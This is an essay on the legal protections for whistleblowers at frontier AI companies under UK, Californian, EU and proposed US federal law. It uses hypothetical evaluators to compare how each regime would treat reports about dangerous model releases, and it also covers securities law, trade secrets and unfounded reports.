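UK law matters for frontier AI staff mainly because Google DeepMind is based in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that a report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of problem. One is that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger can be to just one person and doesn't have to involve a breach of the law.

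The requirement that harm be "likely" is difficult for a frontier evaluator to meet. In a 2004 case about legal obligations, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as "more probable than not". If a tribunal applied that reading to safety, a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe would not qualify, although a 60 per cent chance of one person being hurt would. An evaluator might do better to report a present failing, such as monitoring that doesn't work, if it also breaches a legal obligation.

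A staff member in the UK can report a concern to her employer or to a regulator that the government has listed for that subject. But the UK has no single regulator for AI, so it may not be obvious which one to approach.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, for the AI Act | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees; only safety-related ones for legal dangers | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Employees and many other workers, but not the genuinely self-employed |
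| Which concerns | Breaches of the law; catastrophic risks | Breaches of EU law | Breaches of the law; likely danger to anyone's health or safety |
| Reported to whom | Managers, investigators in the company, the attorney general, federal authorities | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in limited cases | The employer or a listed regulator; others in limited cases |
| What employers may not do | Retaliate, or prevent reports by contract | Retaliate in any form | Dismiss the worker or treat her worse |
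| Remedy | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Compensation and court orders under national law | Compensation, with no upper limit |

### One release, two workers

Suppose an employee and a contractor in San Francisco test the same model and find that it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Their company has followed its framework and told the truth about the results, and it is going to release the model. Both think the release is reckless.

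The employee is an evaluator, so SB 53 covers her. If she has reasonable cause to think the danger is specific, substantial and large enough, she can tell the attorney general without waiting for her managers to answer. If she were instead worried that criminals could direct the model to attack hospital computers, she would probably have no protection, because a human would be directing it.

The contractor has no protection under SB 53 in either case. He could tell a manager, but the company could then end his contract. He could argue in court that he was really an employee, which LawAI thinks might work for someone who works full-time and long-term for one company. It may be safer to give his evidence to the evaluator and let her report it.

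If both worked in Paris under French contracts, the directive would treat them alike. They would need reasonable grounds to think the release breached EU law, for example because the company had not done enough to reduce a systemic risk. Either could report straight to the AI Office. But if the company had met every duty under the AI Act, a French employee could have less protection than a colleague in California, because the directive doesn't cover reports of danger without a suspected breach of EU law.

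The contractor in San Francisco might also write to the AI Office if the company offers its models in Europe. In Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, AIWI founder Karl Koch notes that American regulators similarly accept tips from overseas, although they can do little to protect the people who send them. The contractor would rely entirely on the AI Office to keep his identity secret.

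### Telling another safety organisation

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 and accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, citing a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI did not say what the information was. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked like the company was firing whistleblowers.

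SB 53 would probably not have protected the researchers for sharing the information, even if they were warning about a real danger, because it doesn't protect disclosures to an independent evaluator. Such an evaluator may be one of the few outsiders able to tell whether a concern about a model is correct. Staff can legally report the same concern to the attorney general, but he might not understand it. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that his office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. LawAI adds that he has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous act is legal.

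Company policies fill part of this gap. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and said that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Anthropic's promise was wider than SB 53 in one respect, since the law doesn't protect public criticism, but a company can rewrite a policy. Unless a policy covers danger as well as breaches, it is also of little help to an evaluator who thinks her company has followed its own rules and is still being reckless.

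### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of the gap in federal law. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law on AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Staff would not have to show that more than 50 people could die. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the Act would also cover independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a later version of the bill.

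Under the bill, someone who wins a retaliation case can get her job back and receive double back pay. An evaluator earning $400,000 a year who won after one year would get $800,000. That is far less than the $7.5 million in unvested shares she might have lost, though she might also win damages for those.

The bill was still pending in early November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. In June he and the Democrat Chris Coons had offered an amendment adding nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating that bill either, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame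 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Since the bill has sponsors from both parties, its prospects may depend more on whether leaders find time for it than on which party controls the Senate.

A different federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the protections that staff already have. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of its authors, quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A newer version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict. Anthropic has also drafted a bill that would protect whistleblowers and override some state rules on AI risk. A Californian evaluator could end up with more protection or less, depending on the bills' wording.

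### What a stock market listing changes

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its staff came under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, and pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. Dodd-Frank also applies to private companies, since they too can defraud investors, but a listed company makes many more statements that an evaluator can compare with what she knows.

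A safety concern becomes a securities concern when a company has told investors something false or misleading, and the truth would matter to a reasonable investor. Suppose a company says its safeguards stop nearly all attempts to misuse a model, but an evaluator's tests show that half of them succeed. If she reports this to the SEC and it fines the company $50 million, she could receive between $5 million and $15 million. That might make up for her lost shares, though she could wait years and the SEC might never bring a case. Legal 500 notes that the SEC has already charged two investment advisers with overstating their use of AI, and a company could exaggerate its safety testing in a similar way.

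If the company had instead told investors that half the attempts succeed, she would have no fraud complaint, however dangerous the model was. Anthropic's prospectus warned of catastrophic and existential risks, so an employee can't accuse the company of hiding the general possibility of such harm. Securities law encourages companies to be candid about danger but doesn't require them to reduce it.

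Whistleblowers had already complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in 2024. They alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid any company, listed or not, from obstructing people who want to report a possible violation to the agency. The whistleblowers asked for fines, and OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, and a complaint doesn't oblige it to act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that Grassley cited agreements of this kind when arguing for his bill, saying they had a chilling effect on current and former staff.

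### Trade secrets and unfounded reports

Companies have good reasons to worry about what staff disclose. A report about a model that can help make a weapon may contain dangerous instructions, and a report about a training method could be worth a lot to a competitor. The laws address this mainly by limiting who may receive a report. Under SB 53, concerns go to officials and to people inside the company, and the EU's AI Office encrypts what it receives. LawAI found no requirement that the California attorney general's channel be confidential, which makes the safeguard weaker there than in the EU.

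Trade secret law has the same gap as ordinary whistleblower law. A 2016 federal act protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to the government, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of the law. An evaluator who wants to show officials the details of a legal but dangerous model can't rely on it.

Protection may also encourage reports that turn out to be wrong. Investigating them takes time, and an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file one to make her dismissal look like retaliation. The reasonable-cause standard excludes many careless reports, and the EU directive requires member states to punish people who knowingly report false information. SB 53 also lets a company discipline someone for conduct unrelated to her report. But "clear and convincing" evidence is a demanding standard, and a manager with a good reason to dismiss someone may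 be unable to meet it if he never wrote the reason down.

Investigating staff concerns can be worth the cost even if most of them are mistaken. Suppose a company investigates 100 concerns at $20,000 each and only one is correct. It spends $2 million, which is far less than it saves if that one concern prevents a $100 million accident.

### Whether protection changes behaviour

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and EU protection for reports about the AI Act for about four months, so it is too early to know whether either has led more staff at frontier AI companies to speak up. Ganz and Koch point to research showing that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. These improvements are encouraging, but they don't show that staff use the policies or keep their jobs after reporting.

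Counting reports would not show whether the law matters, because a doubling could mean that staff feel safer or that the models have become more dangerous. The attorney general could learn more by following up with people a year after they report to ask what happened to them, and by comparing how often covered employees and contractors at the same company raise concerns. Contractors see many of the same tests but lack SB 53's protection, so a large difference would suggest that the law matters. However, contractors may also stay quiet because they want their contracts renewed.
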